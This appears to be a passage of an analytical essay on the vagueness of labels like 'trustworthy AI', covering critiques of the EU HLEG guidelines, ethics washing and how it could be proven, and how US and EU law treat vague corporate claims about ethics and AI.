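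Stamboliev and Christiaens examined the EU guidelines and the HLEG's policy recommendations of 2019 with critical discourse analysis, a close reading for the interests and power relations behind a text. They chose these documents over the later AI Act because the guidelines were meant to reconcile ethics with industry before anyone had to work out the details of enforcement. Of the three components of trustworthy AI, they matched "lawful" with legal experts, "ethical" with ethicists, and "robust" with the AI industry. Each group can then read its own demand into "trustworthy".

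They therefore reject the complaint that the phrase is meaningless. It is deliberately open, and in their view it succeeded politically because it gave people with conflicting demands a common framework for negotiating. They also reject Luke Munn's verdict that AI ethics is useless, arguing that ethicists have bargaining power because industry wants them to approve of its products.

Matching components with groups is questionable, since patients and regulators want robust systems at least as much as manufacturers do. Stamboliev and Christiaens admit that they are simplifying, but say that the HLEG itself treated ethics and industry as separate camps. They then give three reasons to think that industry's reading dominates.

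One is that ethics comes after innovation and is applied only once something has gone wrong. They cite a passage in which the HLEG asks how to "best support AI development, deployment and use", and they take this support to be the goal. But the sentence continues "to ensure that everyone can thrive in an AI-based world", so the support is a means to that end. The passage also mentions values that nobody should compromise. The HLEG's hope that producers will gain "a competitive advantage" from trustworthy AI is better evidence, but the HLEG could hope for this and still want ethics when it doesn't sell.

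Stamboliev and Christiaens also object that the HLEG only recommended building values into a system's design, rather than requiring it. But the HLEG had no power to require anything, so this tells us little about whose interests it favoured. The fire extinguisher comparison also fits poorly with the rule that a developer should not go ahead with a system if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, because that rule applies before any harm has been done.

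Their next reason is that the HLEG left out conflicts between ethics and business. Its section on tensions deals only with conflicts between ethical principles, such as autonomy and the prevention of harm. Stamboliev and Christiaens contrast this with Amazon's use of software to sift job applications, which turned out to be biased against women. They argue that fairness in that case conflicted with the company's interest in cheap screening rather than with another ethical principle.

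The omission can be read in two ways. If developers may weigh fairness only against other ethical principles, a company cannot use its costs as an excuse for bias. But the HLEG also told developers to identify the interests at stake, and a company might well include its own. The guidelines do mention business elsewhere. Evers (2024) points out in *Talking Past Each Other?* that the HLEG asked for transparency about business models and counted price collusion among the sources of unfairness, but gave each point no more than a sentence.

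The HLEG's rule on trade-offs can stop a particular AI system, and its policy recommendations included a ban on mass scoring. Stamboliev and Christiaens therefore go too far when they say that the HLEG ruled out asking whether to pursue an AI project at all. Their criticism is stronger when applied to AI in general. The HLEG wrote that Europe must decide what kind of "AI-immersed future" it wants, which assumes that the future will be immersed in AI. In the same policy recommendations, it expected half of all employees to need substantial retraining within four years and asked governments to help people adapt. According to Stamboliev and Christiaens, it gave little thought to workers who might oppose having algorithms manage them.

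The last ground is the strongest. The pilot assessment list addresses a "you" who has "your data sets" and can commission a study of a system's effects on fundamental rights. This can only be someone fairly senior in the organisation that builds or uses the system. The HLEG recommended involving "all stakeholders in a company, organization or institution", and those it listed, such as management, human resources and quality assurance, all work inside the organisation. It briefly mentioned involving outsiders, and anyone interested could sign up to test the list, but a patient or a junior employee could not answer most of the questions.

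Even so, addressing questions to managers does not by itself give them power. A tax return is addressed to the taxpayer, who doesn't decide how much he owes. The imbalance in the guidelines arises because the managers who answer the questions also judge the answers, and they don't have to show them to anyone else.

Together, the passages show that the HLEG took the spread of AI for granted and left assessment to developers. They don't show that industry caused this, and Stamboliev and Christiaens deliberately left the drafting history out of their study. Metzinger and Pachl's testimony about the deleted "red lines" is more direct evidence of industry's influence, but it comes from only two people.

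Stamboliev and Christiaens see three possible futures and favour the third. Ethicists could keep bargaining from a weaker position, industry could absorb them until "ethical" is only decorative, or ethicists could openly contest industry's reading of "trustworthy" and give the word their own meaning. The third course would give "trustworthy" more descriptive content, at least among ethicists, but it would also break up the coalition that the word's vagueness made possible.

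### Agreement on words and agreement on content

People who say that the world broadly agrees on AI ethics often cite Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's study of 84 documents. The researchers sorted the contents by hand and found that five principles each appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (not doing harm), responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed on what these principles, including responsibility, meant, why they mattered and whom they concerned.

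Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping AI Ethics*, used software to study a larger collection. They started with 730 documents cited in earlier surveys and lists, and kept 436 after excluding any that they could not open, that were not final texts in English, that did not deal with AI ethics, or that made no recommendations. The software grouped short passages by which words occurred together. This produced two technical groups, two regulatory ones, one about business and innovation, and one too general to classify.

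They then repeated the analysis for each theme separately. The 279 documents on trust divided along the same lines as the whole collection. The 154 on responsibility did too, although the technical group shrank. In the 159 documents on sustainability, the legal and technical groups moved further apart, which suggests that lawyers and engineers discuss sustainability in different terms.

Engineers, regulators and businesses all seem to have adopted "trust" while otherwise keeping their own vocabularies. This is only weak evidence that they mean different things by it, because the software grouped the full text of the documents, not just the sentences about trust. Nearly two thirds of the documents share the theme, so selecting for it was also unlikely to change the results much. The counts need caution too, because they probably depend a great deal on the search terms. Gornet and colleagues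 put only 106 documents under privacy, although their own list of common words has "privacy" in 305.

Evers looked at meaning more directly, in texts that the European Commission, Google and Microsoft published between 2017 and June 2023. She distinguished between using the same words and meaning the same things by them. The words matched closely, as all three had principles of safety, privacy, accountability and fairness. Google dealt with transparency under accountability, and Microsoft discussed benefits to society in other documents.

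The meanings were harder to compare. On transparency, the EU guidelines asked developers to document their data and algorithms so that others could trace a decision. Microsoft wrote more generally that people should be able to understand how AI systems behave, and Google wrote the least about it. Evers argues that such abstract statements made it impossible to tell whether the companies agreed with the Commission (Evers treats the guidelines as the Commission's, although the HLEG wrote them).

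Disagreements became public when the Commission began to plan binding law. Its 2021 proposal for an AI Act would have given authorities full access to the data that developers used to train and test certain systems, and in some cases to the source code. Google and Microsoft objected, citing security, data protection and trade secrets. The Commission also wanted the data sets for high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Google replied that this was not technically feasible. Microsoft proposed instead that such systems should provide "a similar quality of service" to the demographic groups they affect.

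Evers suspects that Microsoft wanted more freedom to choose its own methods, which is plausible. But Microsoft's proposal is more specific than the word "fair", and the triage program would probably not meet it because of the patients who speak through an interpreter. The prospect of a binding rule led Microsoft to say what it meant by fairness, which several years of shared principles had not done.

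Evers studied only three organisations, chose and interpreted the passages herself, and does not claim to have proved that the proposed law caused the change. People can also disagree about a legal duty while agreeing on what a word means. Google may have shared the Commission's idea of transparency but thought that handing over data went too far. Still, a reader who had seen only the principles of 2018 and 2019 would have had little reason to expect the dispute.

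### Content that comes later

The defence of open labels can be set out as an argument:

1. People who disagree about AI must act together before they can settle their disagreements.
2. They would not all accept a label with definite content.
3. They will accept an open label, and this helps them to cooperate.
4. Somebody will give the label definite content later.
5. Therefore it is better to start with an open label.

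The first premise is hard to deny, because companies are already selling AI systems and nobody expects philosophers to agree on ethics first. The second is true only of some content. The HLEG could not agree on a list of red lines, but it did agree that AI systems should not pose as human. The third is less certain than it looks. The HLEG produced its guidelines together, but the Commission had appointed its members and assigned them the task, and they might have cooperated just as well under a less appealing title.

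The weakest premise is the prediction that vague labels will be given specific meanings later. Anyone who benefits from the vagueness has a reason to delay that. If it never happens, the labels only postpone the disagreement, and in the meantime companies can enjoy the praise the labels carry.

To support the prediction, a later text would have to set criteria that a system could fail. It would have to build on the earlier agreement, since otherwise the label would have contributed nothing. All the original parties, not just the strongest, would need a say in the criteria. People would also have to stop using the word in its open sense, or say which sense they meant. It would count against the prediction if each new text left the details to the next one, as the guidelines left them to an assessment list and ALTAI left them to developers.

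The evidence from the EU is mixed. The AI Act contains criteria that a system can fail, but Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk, a narrower idea than the HLEG had in mind. Evers's study suggests that the earlier agreement on principles did little to settle the argument over transparency.

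"Sustainability" is a useful test because people have had much longer to give it a precise meaning. In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development, set up through the United Nations, popularised a definition of sustainable development as development that meets the needs of the present without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. Supporters of green growth and of degrowth could both accept this. In 2020 the EU passed a law on which economic activities count as environmentally sustainable investments, and officials then wrote detailed criteria for it. One way for a new gas-fired power station to qualify, for example, is to emit less than 270 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour and meet certain other conditions. Supporters and opponents of gas could agree on whether a power station meets that limit.

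So a vague word can acquire criteria that people can check. But these criteria came largely from one side of the coalition, as Laclau would have predicted. A list of approved investments suits people who want greener growth. It leaves out the degrowth activists' main demand, since an economy that invested only in approved activities could still use more energy every year. The criteria also remained in dispute, and Austria went to court over the decision to include gas and nuclear power. Outside legal uses, politicians and advertisers used "sustainable" as freely as before.

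"Sustainable" also had a shared idea behind it, which "trustworthy AI" lacks. Foresters had long understood the word to mean cutting no more wood than grows back, and both sides of the environmental debate still accept that people should not use up what they depend on. They disagree about what this requires, so their dispute resembles those Gallie described, in which the parties share an exemplar. People who call AI trustworthy may be thinking of an accurate instrument, an honest manufacturer or a fair procedure. Whoever fills in the details later can choose any of these and claim to be carrying out the original agreement.

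## Ethics washing and what would prove it

A company that sells AI can benefit from being called "trustworthy" as long as nobody settles what the word requires. Many critics suspect that some companies want the word left undefined, and accuse them of ethics washing, which means using ethical language to gain credit or avoid regulation without changing their conduct to match. Critics disagree about what a company must have done to deserve the accusation, and especially about whether it must have meant to deceive anyone.

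### From hotel towels to AI ethics

The term "ethics washing" is modeled on "greenwashing". According to *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (Seele and Schultz, 2022), the biologist Jay Westerveld coined that word in 1986 for hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet but really wanted to cut their laundry bills. Reusing towels does save water, so the hotels had said nothing false, but they took environmental credit for a measure meant to save money.

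Researchers usually assume that greenwashing is deliberate, but some of the definitions that Seele and Schultz collected don't require intent. One, from 2017, requires only that a company has a poor environmental record and speaks well of it. Another requires an outside accusation, so a polluter that nobody had accused would not be greenwashing.

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term "ethics washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner worried at least as much about governments as about companies. He thought that policymakers who were unable or unwilling to regulate technology were choosing ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option. A minister who does this may sincerely believe that a code of ethics will be enough. His example of a company is Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which had received the health data of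 1.6 million people without a legal basis. On a conference panel, a member of its ethics team repeatedly stressed, perhaps sincerely, how ethically DeepMind acted and blamed the British government for the scandal.

Thomas Metzinger, a member of the HLEG, treats intention as essential to ethics washing. In his April 2019 article, he accused industry of staging debates about ethics "to buy time", so that the public would look elsewhere and effective regulation would come late or not at all. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes the passage and agrees with it. Haggstrom was not a neutral judge, however, because he had worked with Metzinger on texts that the HLEG did not use. According to Times Higher Education, Metzinger also told a meeting of university leaders in Paris that technology firms were funding academic research to create an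 illusion of action.

Luciano Floridi, another member of the HLEG, distinguished several forms of the accusation in the same year, and Seele and Schultz reproduce his definitions. "Ethics bluewashing" means making unsupported or misleading claims, or taking superficial measures, to appear more ethical than one is. "Ethics lobbying" means exploiting ethics to delay, weaken or avoid necessary legislation. "Ethics shopping" means choosing whichever principles justify what one already does. A company could do any one of these without the others. Floridi thought a single public standard, such as the EU guidelines, would at least make ethics shopping easier to notice.

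Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, links the term to technology companies adopting the appearance of ethical behaviour out of self-interest. Self-interest is easier to establish than deceit, but it proves less, because honest companies are self-interested too. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, gives a more practical test. Her example of "ethics/trustwashing" is a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. She treats AI washing in general as strategic deception, but an outsider could recognise her example without knowing anyone's motives.

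| | What happens | Must anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner | Ethics takes the place of regulation | No |
| Metzinger | Industry keeps ethical debates going to hold off the law | Yes, in order to gain time |
| Floridi, on bluewashing | Somebody makes unsupported claims or takes superficial measures | Yes, in order to look better |
| Bietti | Companies adopt the appearance of ethical behaviour | They act from self-interest, but need not lie |
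| Elsayed's example | A company makes a pledge with nothing behind it | Not for an outsider to recognise it |

The definitions of ethics washing that are easiest to satisfy are also the least damning. A critic may show only that a code of ethics has replaced a law, as Wagner feared, yet leave readers believing that somebody planned it.

### Credit, conduct and regulation

The accusation combines up to three claims, each of which can be true when the others are false:

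1. The organisation claims credit for being ethical.
2. Its conduct does not match.
3. The claim serves to delay or replace regulation.

Critics can usually show that a company claims credit, because it does so in public. To show that its conduct doesn't match, they need a statement specific enough for some conduct to contradict it. No particular act breaks a promise to be "appropriately cautious". Ethics washing is therefore hardest to prove for the labels that most readily arouse suspicion.

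A critic can instead compare a company's conduct with what readers reasonably took the label to mean, or ask what changed after the company adopted the label. But if nothing changed, the company may already have been careful.

Seele and Schultz mention a case of apparent hypocrisy that Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported from the World Economic Forum in 2019. Business leaders there praised "human-centered AI" in public but said in private that they were racing to automate their own workforces. Their private remarks are good evidence that they wanted to look better than their plans justified. But the remarks do not strictly contradict the praise, because "human-centered" does not rule out replacing workers. An executive could say that automation frees people from dull jobs.

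The claim about regulation is ambiguous because "serves" can refer to a purpose or an effect. Companies may try to hold off a law and fail, or they may hold one off without trying because legislators read their principles and conclude that the companies are handling the problem well.

A label can have either fault, thinness or washing, without the other. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) treats them as the same fault when he describes ethics washing as applying a "meaningless kitemark" (a British quality mark) and compares it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. The doctor's certificate makes a false claim that a second doctor could disprove, so it is not meaningless.

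| | Conduct matches the impression given | Conduct does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Thin label | A small firm advertises "responsible AI", means it, and tests its products thoroughly | The maker of the triage program calls it "trustworthy" and hides its weakness from the hospital |
| Precise claim | The maker reports that the program misses 20 of every 100 urgent patients who speak through an interpreter, and it does | Volkswagen certified diesel cars as meeting American emission limits, which they met only during official tests |

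Volkswagen's claim was precise enough for outsiders to refute. Researchers at West Virginia University measured its cars' exhaust on the road and found far more nitrogen oxides than the limits allowed. The hospital that bought the "trustworthy" program has no comparably precise claim to test. But many honest companies also use thin labels without thinking about it, so a thin label alone is poor evidence of dishonesty.

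The table leaves out people who mean well and do harm. Robin Berjon calls this "ethicswishing", and observes that much of the misery in history came from people acting in good faith on values they believed were moral. If the small firm's founders are sincere but don't know how to test software, their conduct doesn't match their label, although they have deceived only themselves. Metzinger's definition would not cover them, but their customers are no better off for the founders' sincerity.

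### Did ethics delay regulation in the EU?

Metzinger's charge contains an argument about cause and effect, which can be set out in steps:

1. Companies that sell AI would rather make voluntary commitments than obey binding law.
2. For this reason, they start or prolong debates about ethics.
3. Legislators wait while the debate goes on, or accept its results in place of a law.
4. Therefore, debates of this kind make the law come later, or make it weaker, than it would otherwise have been.

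The EU is a good test because it produced both the guidelines and a law. There is plenty of evidence for the first step. In 2019 Klöver and Fanta reported that the lobby association Digitaleurope saw little need for stricter laws, and Evers found that Google and Microsoft objected to parts of the law the Commission proposed in 2021. In *Geist aus der Flasche*, an interview in Forschung & Lehre in summer 2021, Metzinger said that large companies wanted only voluntary commitments and openly threatened to leave Europe if the EU began to regulate. He granted them one good argument, that high standards might drive research to countries with low ones. But a threat to leave is ordinary lobbying and contains no ethical language.

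The evidence that companies prolonged the debate on purpose is weaker. The Commission, not industry, set up the HLEG and told it to write guidelines. Metzinger said in the interview that companies stage "pseudo-debates" to buy time, and that they became evasive when asked what ethical behaviour in business would mean. He also said that ethics was a decoration for them. Their evasiveness suggests this, but people without a plan can be evasive too.

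Klöver and Fanta extended the suspicion to governments, citing Germany's Data Ethics Commission as a committee that might substitute for regulation. In October 2019, however, the commission itself called for regulation, recommending binding rules graded by risk and a ban on the most harmful uses of algorithms.

The best evidence that legislators waited is that the HLEG, which also had to advise the Commission on regulation, interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared that the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time. Klöver and Fanta pointed out that this suited Digitaleurope and its members. Work on ethics did displace work on regulation for several months, but a shortage of time was enough to cause that. The interruption may have made the advice on regulation worse, but the HLEG still published it by June 2019, as the Commission had wanted.

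In July 2019, Ursula von der Leyen, soon to be president of the Commission, promised to propose legislation on AI within her first 100 days. The Commission instead published a White Paper, a document for discussion, in February 2020. Many members of the HLEG were disappointed that the paper was too vague and came too soon, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, in which two of the group's ethicists took stock. One would not expect these complaints from people whose work was delaying a law. The Commission proposed the legislation in April 2021.

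The AI Act became law in 2024 and contains prohibitions, including some that resemble the "red lines" missing from the guidelines. This refutes the strongest version of the charge, that ethics would prevent regulation. It also answers part of Wagner's 2018 criticism, because the Commission did carry out its threat to regulate AI. Wagner had complained that the Commission didn't specify when or how it would do so, which meant that people's rights would become binding only after companies had violated them often and publicly enough.

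But the Act does not rule out that the ethics work delayed legislation, since nobody knows when the EU would have legislated without the guidelines. The EU took just over three years to turn the proposal into law, compared with more than four for its General Data Protection Regulation, so if the ethics debate caused a delay, it was probably before the proposal in April 2021. A critic can fairly say that the Commission should have started drafting in 2018. The Act alone also cannot show whether it would have been stricter if industry had not helped shape the ideas behind it.

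In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reported. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in an open letter a year earlier, which supports the claim that companies want regulation to come later. But the postponement doesn't show that ethical language helped them get a delay. Companies that can ask for one openly have less need of an ethics debate to get it, and these companies complained about complicated rules and lost competitiveness. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would need were not ready.

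The EU record is consistent with a delay of some months, but there is little evidence of a longer one. The best-documented interruption can be explained without any intention to deceive.

### How researchers have looked for washing

Greenwashing is easier to study than ethics washing because researchers can estimate pollution without relying on the polluter's account of it. A 2016 study by Christopher Marquis and colleagues, whose definition Seele and Schultz quote, covered 4,750 companies headquartered in 45 countries. For each company, the researchers compared the share of environmental indicators it disclosed with the share of its environmental damage those indicators represented. A company that disclosed mainly its less damaging indicators would appear more open than it was. Companies that did more damage were less likely to disclose selectively in this way, particularly in countries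 where they faced closer scrutiny. The method can detect a misleading pattern but not the reason for it, since figures on less damaging activities may simply be easier to collect.

AI has no unit of damage comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide, so researchers have mostly compared companies' documents with whatever else they make public, as de Laat did for 24 companies.

Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 guidelines and asked how far people put them into practice. He drew on an experiment in which Andrew McNamara and colleagues tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short cases that called for a decision, and showed only some of the participants the code. Seeing the code made no significant difference to the participants' decisions.

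This result is discouraging for anyone who writes guidelines. But the participants read the code once and decided imaginary cases, and a study of this size could miss a small effect. We also can't learn anything about washing from it, because sincere guidelines can be ineffective and there is no reason to doubt that the association meant what it wrote.

Critics who allege ethics washing often cite how companies have treated their ethics boards and teams. On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council to help it apply its AI principles, and dissolved it nine days later. The council never advised Google on anything, so any credit Google gained from the announcement was unearned. However, Google dissolved the council after employees protested against one member's views, so the episode does not show that Google would have ignored the council's advice.

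How a company treats unwelcome advice is more revealing. Seele and Schultz recall the case of Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 Gebru said that Google had fired her after she criticised biases in AI systems and the company's approach to hiring minorities. Google later dismissed Mitchell too. It maintained that Gebru had resigned and that Mitchell had broken its code of conduct. If Gebru's account is right, Google got rid of an expert for doing the job it had hired her to do. That would be strong evidence of a mismatch between the company's words and its actions, though it concerns only one team and the facts are disputed.

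Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for taking an organisation's ethics seriously. The organisation should:

- involve everyone affected, early and regularly
- allow independent outside oversight
- explain why it took its decisions
- keep a stable list of standards and justify the choice
- not use ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights
- state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law

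He calls approaches that meet these criteria "thick", by which he means rigorous, not descriptive. In 2018 he thought both DeepMind and the Commission fell short on many of the criteria. An outsider can check most of them without guessing at motives. These checks would expose an empty pledge, but not a company that set up everything the criteria require and then ignored the advice it received.

Proof of intent usually has to come from inside an organisation. Tafani (2022), in *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, argues that technology giants deliberately spread talk of AI ethics to avoid legal regulation, and compares their funding of research to the tobacco industry's. Funding from interested companies is a good reason to read research sceptically, but it does not by itself prove intent. The proof that tobacco companies set out to mislead the public came from internal papers that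 lawsuits brought to light, including a 1969 memo that described doubt as "our product". A comparable memo from an AI company, recommending a code of ethics to keep legislators busy, would prove that company's intent.

### Ethics bashing

Some critics do not think they need such evidence. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) calls it naive, "and in fact ridiculous", to suppose that "techno-capitalists" have a legitimate interest in ethics, and asserts that they typically hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their projects. If companies are irresponsible when they have no ethicists and ethics washing when they do, no company could show that it was innocent. "Ethics washing" would then express disapproval but describe almost nothing, and its users make the same complaint about the approving label "trustworthy".

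Bietti calls the wider tendency "ethics bashing". She accepts that ethics washing is on the rise, but thinks that critics have begun to trivialise moral philosophy by identifying it with ethics boards and self-regulation. She argues that they wrongly treat philosophy as a communications strategy that covers up bad behaviour, see it as an alternative to political representation and organising, and dismiss it as ivory-tower theorising about practical problems. She regards ethics as a way of enquiring into which policies are better, or a "mode of enquiry that aims at a better world" (quoted in Phan, 2022, *Economies of Virtue*).

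Critics of washing rely on ethics of this sort. They have to explain why it is wrong for a company to take credit it has not earned, and why people would be better off with a law than a promise. Metzinger saw no conflict between attacking ethics washing and wanting more ethics. He had asked for a professorship in the applied ethics of AI at every European university.

Bietti's defence gives the companies less support. An enquiry has to be able to reach an unwelcome answer, so it is fair to ask whether a company's ethical review could have ended in a decision not to release the product. Outsiders cannot tell from Microsoft's report, which gives the number of reviews but not how many ended in refusal.

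Harcourt has a different complaint, which he calls "us-washing". He thinks people who blame AI flatter themselves, because its faults are human. A society that tells cashiers to smile when they give change should expect chatbots that offer condolences. He is right that customers share some of these values, but they share them very unequally with the people who design and sell the products. The patients who speak through an interpreter had no part in deciding how the triage program would treat them.

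According to Hendrix's summary in *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* (2022), Luke Munn's "The uselessness of AI ethics" (2022) pointed to more than 80 lists of ethical principles, most of them vague and many without any means of enforcement. Munn called the principles "meaningless" because people dispute what they require, "isolated" because the industry and the education of engineers largely ignore ethics, and "toothless" because nothing happens to those who break them. He wanted people to think more about systems of oppression, and about accuracy and auditing.

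The philosopher Björn Lundgren replied that Munn had criticized guidelines rather than ethics, and had drawn the wrong conclusion about the guidelines. Lundgren granted that some of the criticism was warranted for some guidelines. But he thought guidelines were still in their "methodological adolescence", and that their authors could fix the faults, as several had already begun to do. He also argued that various guidelines already contained what Munn proposed. The EU guidelines support this claim, since their accountability requirement includes the possibility of an audit.

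Munn's three faults need different remedies. A principle with no definite meaning needs criteria, and engineers who have never studied ethics need teaching. A principle that nobody can enforce may already be clear, so criteria alone would not fix it. None of these faults is evidence that the people who wrote the principles were insincere. Lundgren convincingly rebuts the claim that guidelines must be useless, but a better-written guideline would still have to change what developers do. McNamara's experiment gave developers a real code and found no evidence that it changed their decisions.

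## When a claim is too vague to be false in law

Anyone can make the moral charge of ethics washing, but investors or customers who want their money back have to persuade a court that a company said something false or misleading. Judges have therefore often had to decide whether corporate praise contains any claim that could be false.

### Puffery

US lawyers call a claim "puffery" if it is too general for a reasonable investor or buyer to rely on. A café's claim to serve "the best coffee in town" is puffery, so a customer who finds better coffee elsewhere cannot sue. "No added sugar" is different, because a customer may well rely on it and a laboratory can test it.

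American courts have applied this rule to companies' statements about their ethics. In 2010 Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard after an internal investigation found that he had broken the company's code of conduct. The share price fell, and a union pension fund sued, arguing that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by promoting its ethical standards while its chief executive ignored them.

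The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument in January 2017 in Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard. The D&O Diary (2017), a blog about company directors' liability, quotes the judges as saying that a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational", so statements about it are not "objectively verifiable". The judges also feared that ruling otherwise would turn all corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud.

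"Objectively verifiable" means much the same as "checkable". A code sets out how people ought to behave, and breaking it doesn't make it false, just as a theft doesn't make the law against theft false. This argument is convincing for the code itself, but it would be less convincing for an executive's assurance to investors that everyone at the company followed it.

Two years later, in *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered slightly fuller statements by the health insurer Cigna. Cigna had bought HealthSpring, which sold insurance under Medicare, the US government's programme for older people, for $3.8 billion in 2012. In its annual report for 2013, Cigna said that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements" and expected to keep allocating "significant resources" to compliance. In a pamphlet on ethics,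 it added, "we have a responsibility to act with integrity in all we do".

Between April 2014 and December 2015 the Medicare regulator sent Cigna more than 75 notices about breaches of its rules. In January 2016 it stopped the company from enrolling new Medicare customers. Cigna's shares fell from $140.13 to $135.85 over the next four days, and shareholders sued.

They lost. The judges called the pamphlet a "textbook example" of puffery, and thought no reasonable investor would read the annual reports as an assurance that Cigna was obeying the rules. They contrasted Cigna with Jinkosolar, a solar panel maker whose investors had been able to sue. Jinkosolar's prospectus had described the pollution equipment at its factories, environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day, and a penalty-free record up to the end of 2009.

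A statement can be puffery in law and still describe something. Cigna's claim to have established policies would have been false if the company had none. But the shareholders complained that Cigna had broken the rules, which a company can do even if it has policies. The sentence about integrity describes much less, since it is hard to think of a discovery that would refute it.

### False claims about using AI

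On 18 March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) announced charges against two investment advisers for making false and misleading statements about AI. Delphia, in Toronto, had told clients that it "put[s] collective data to work to make our artificial intelligence smarter", and that this would let it spot successful companies before everyone else. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts".

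Delphia's promise to be smarter than the market is ordinary boasting, and a court might well have ignored it if Delphia had said nothing else. But Delphia also said it had an AI system that learned from its clients' data, and the SEC found that it had no such system. According to Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024), Delphia admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 and then kept making the claim. Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000.

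Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning. The SEC also had less to prove than Cigna's shareholders, because it didn't have to show that anyone had relied on the statements or lost money. Still, its orders concern whether a particular technology existed, which people could agree on even if they disagree about the merits of AI.

Private investors have done less well. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, looked at nine rulings on motions to dismiss AI-related securities class actions filed between January 2023 and June 2025. The courts granted all nine motions at least in part.

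In Dolly v. GitLab, one of the best-known dismissals, investors accused a software company of exaggerating what its AI could do. A court in California dismissed the case in August 2025. According to Mondaq's *Not Just Copyright Litigation*, the court thought that "we feel good about our ability to compete" was too vague to give investors any particular impression. The investors also challenged a more specific claim, "we already have 14 AI features available to our customers". Vagueness was probably not the problem there, since anyone can count features. Keystone, a consultancy, notes that the investors had also failed to show falsity or intent.

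Plaintiffs have got further in challenging some specific claims. In Delaware, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled partly against the defence in a fraud case about an AI product. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) interprets the ruling as a sign that the state's courts will not always excuse false claims about AI as puffery. A company runs this risk when it seeks investment by presenting its AI as a working product and the product doesn't work.

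NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that a judge in California let customers sue Anthropic for advertising "5x or 20x more usage" with its more expensive subscriptions. The customers say that these multiples hold for each five-hour session but not for the weekly limits. Anthropic replies that reasonable consumers would take the phrase to mean usage per session. The phrase is ambiguous rather than vague, because one can check whether it is true on either reading. The judge decided only that the customers' reading was plausible enough for the case to continue.

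None of these cases is about ethics. No US court or regulator appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether a company made a false statement by calling its AI "responsible" or "trustworthy". The nearest ruling on "safe" seems to be Lamontagne v. Tesla, in which investors challenged statements about the timing, abilities and safety of Tesla's self-driving technology. According to the Daily Journal, the court dismissed the case because many of the statements were predictions, puffery or accompanied by enough warnings. The ruling does not settle how a court would treat a flat statement that an AI system is safe. "Safe" describes more than "responsible" does, since a record of injuries is evidence against it.

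The lack of rulings may mean that lawyers regard "responsible AI" as puffery and advise clients not to sue over it, or just that few investors have yet lost money by believing the label. Regulators, too, have concentrated on other claims. Cooley (2026), another law firm, reports that SEC examiners planned to review in 2026 what firms say about their AI capabilities.

### The EU's rule on green claims

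EU law now treats vague environmental claims in almost the opposite way. *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) prohibits "generic environmental claims" unless the trader can demonstrate excellent environmental performance that is officially recognised and relevant to the claim. Member states have had to apply the directive since 27 September 2026.

This law defines an environmental claim as a voluntary commercial message stating or implying that a product, brand or trader benefits the environment, does it no harm, harms it less than others do, or has improved its environmental impact. The claim is generic if the trader makes it in writing or speech, outside a sustainability label, without specifying it "in clear and prominent terms on the same medium". "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic on its own. A company makes a specific claim if it prints on the package that all the energy used to make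 the package came from renewable sources. That claim is lawful if it is true and not otherwise misleading.

A trader can still use some generic words if the product has earned the EU Ecolabel or an officially recognised national equivalent, such as Germany's Blue Angel. Top performance under another EU law can also justify a generic claim. For example, a product with a class A energy rating may be called "energy efficient". Unsupported generic claims are on the EU's blacklist of commercial practices, so according to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), nobody has to show that such a claim affected a consumer's decision. A trader in the EU can lose a case because its claims are generic, whereas Cigna won for that reason.

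The two approaches assume different things about readers. American judges assume that a reasonable investor learns nothing from vague praise and so cannot be misled by it. A ban on "eco-friendly" makes sense only if shoppers do infer something from the word, perhaps more than the product can justify. The US Federal Trade Commission takes the second view in its Green Guides, which, according to JD Supra, treat general claims of environmental benefit as presumptively misleading. Which assumption fits "responsible AI" depends on what customers infer from the term, and a survey could help to find out.

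The EU's ban doesn't cover claims about AI ethics. A company that advertises "green AI" to consumers without explanation may break the new rule, but "responsible AI" makes no environmental claim on its face. In the directive, EU legislators did warn traders not to base a generic claim such as "sustainable" or "responsible" on environmental performance alone, because these words also concern other things, such as social characteristics. They evidently thought that "responsible" covered more than an ecolabel could support.

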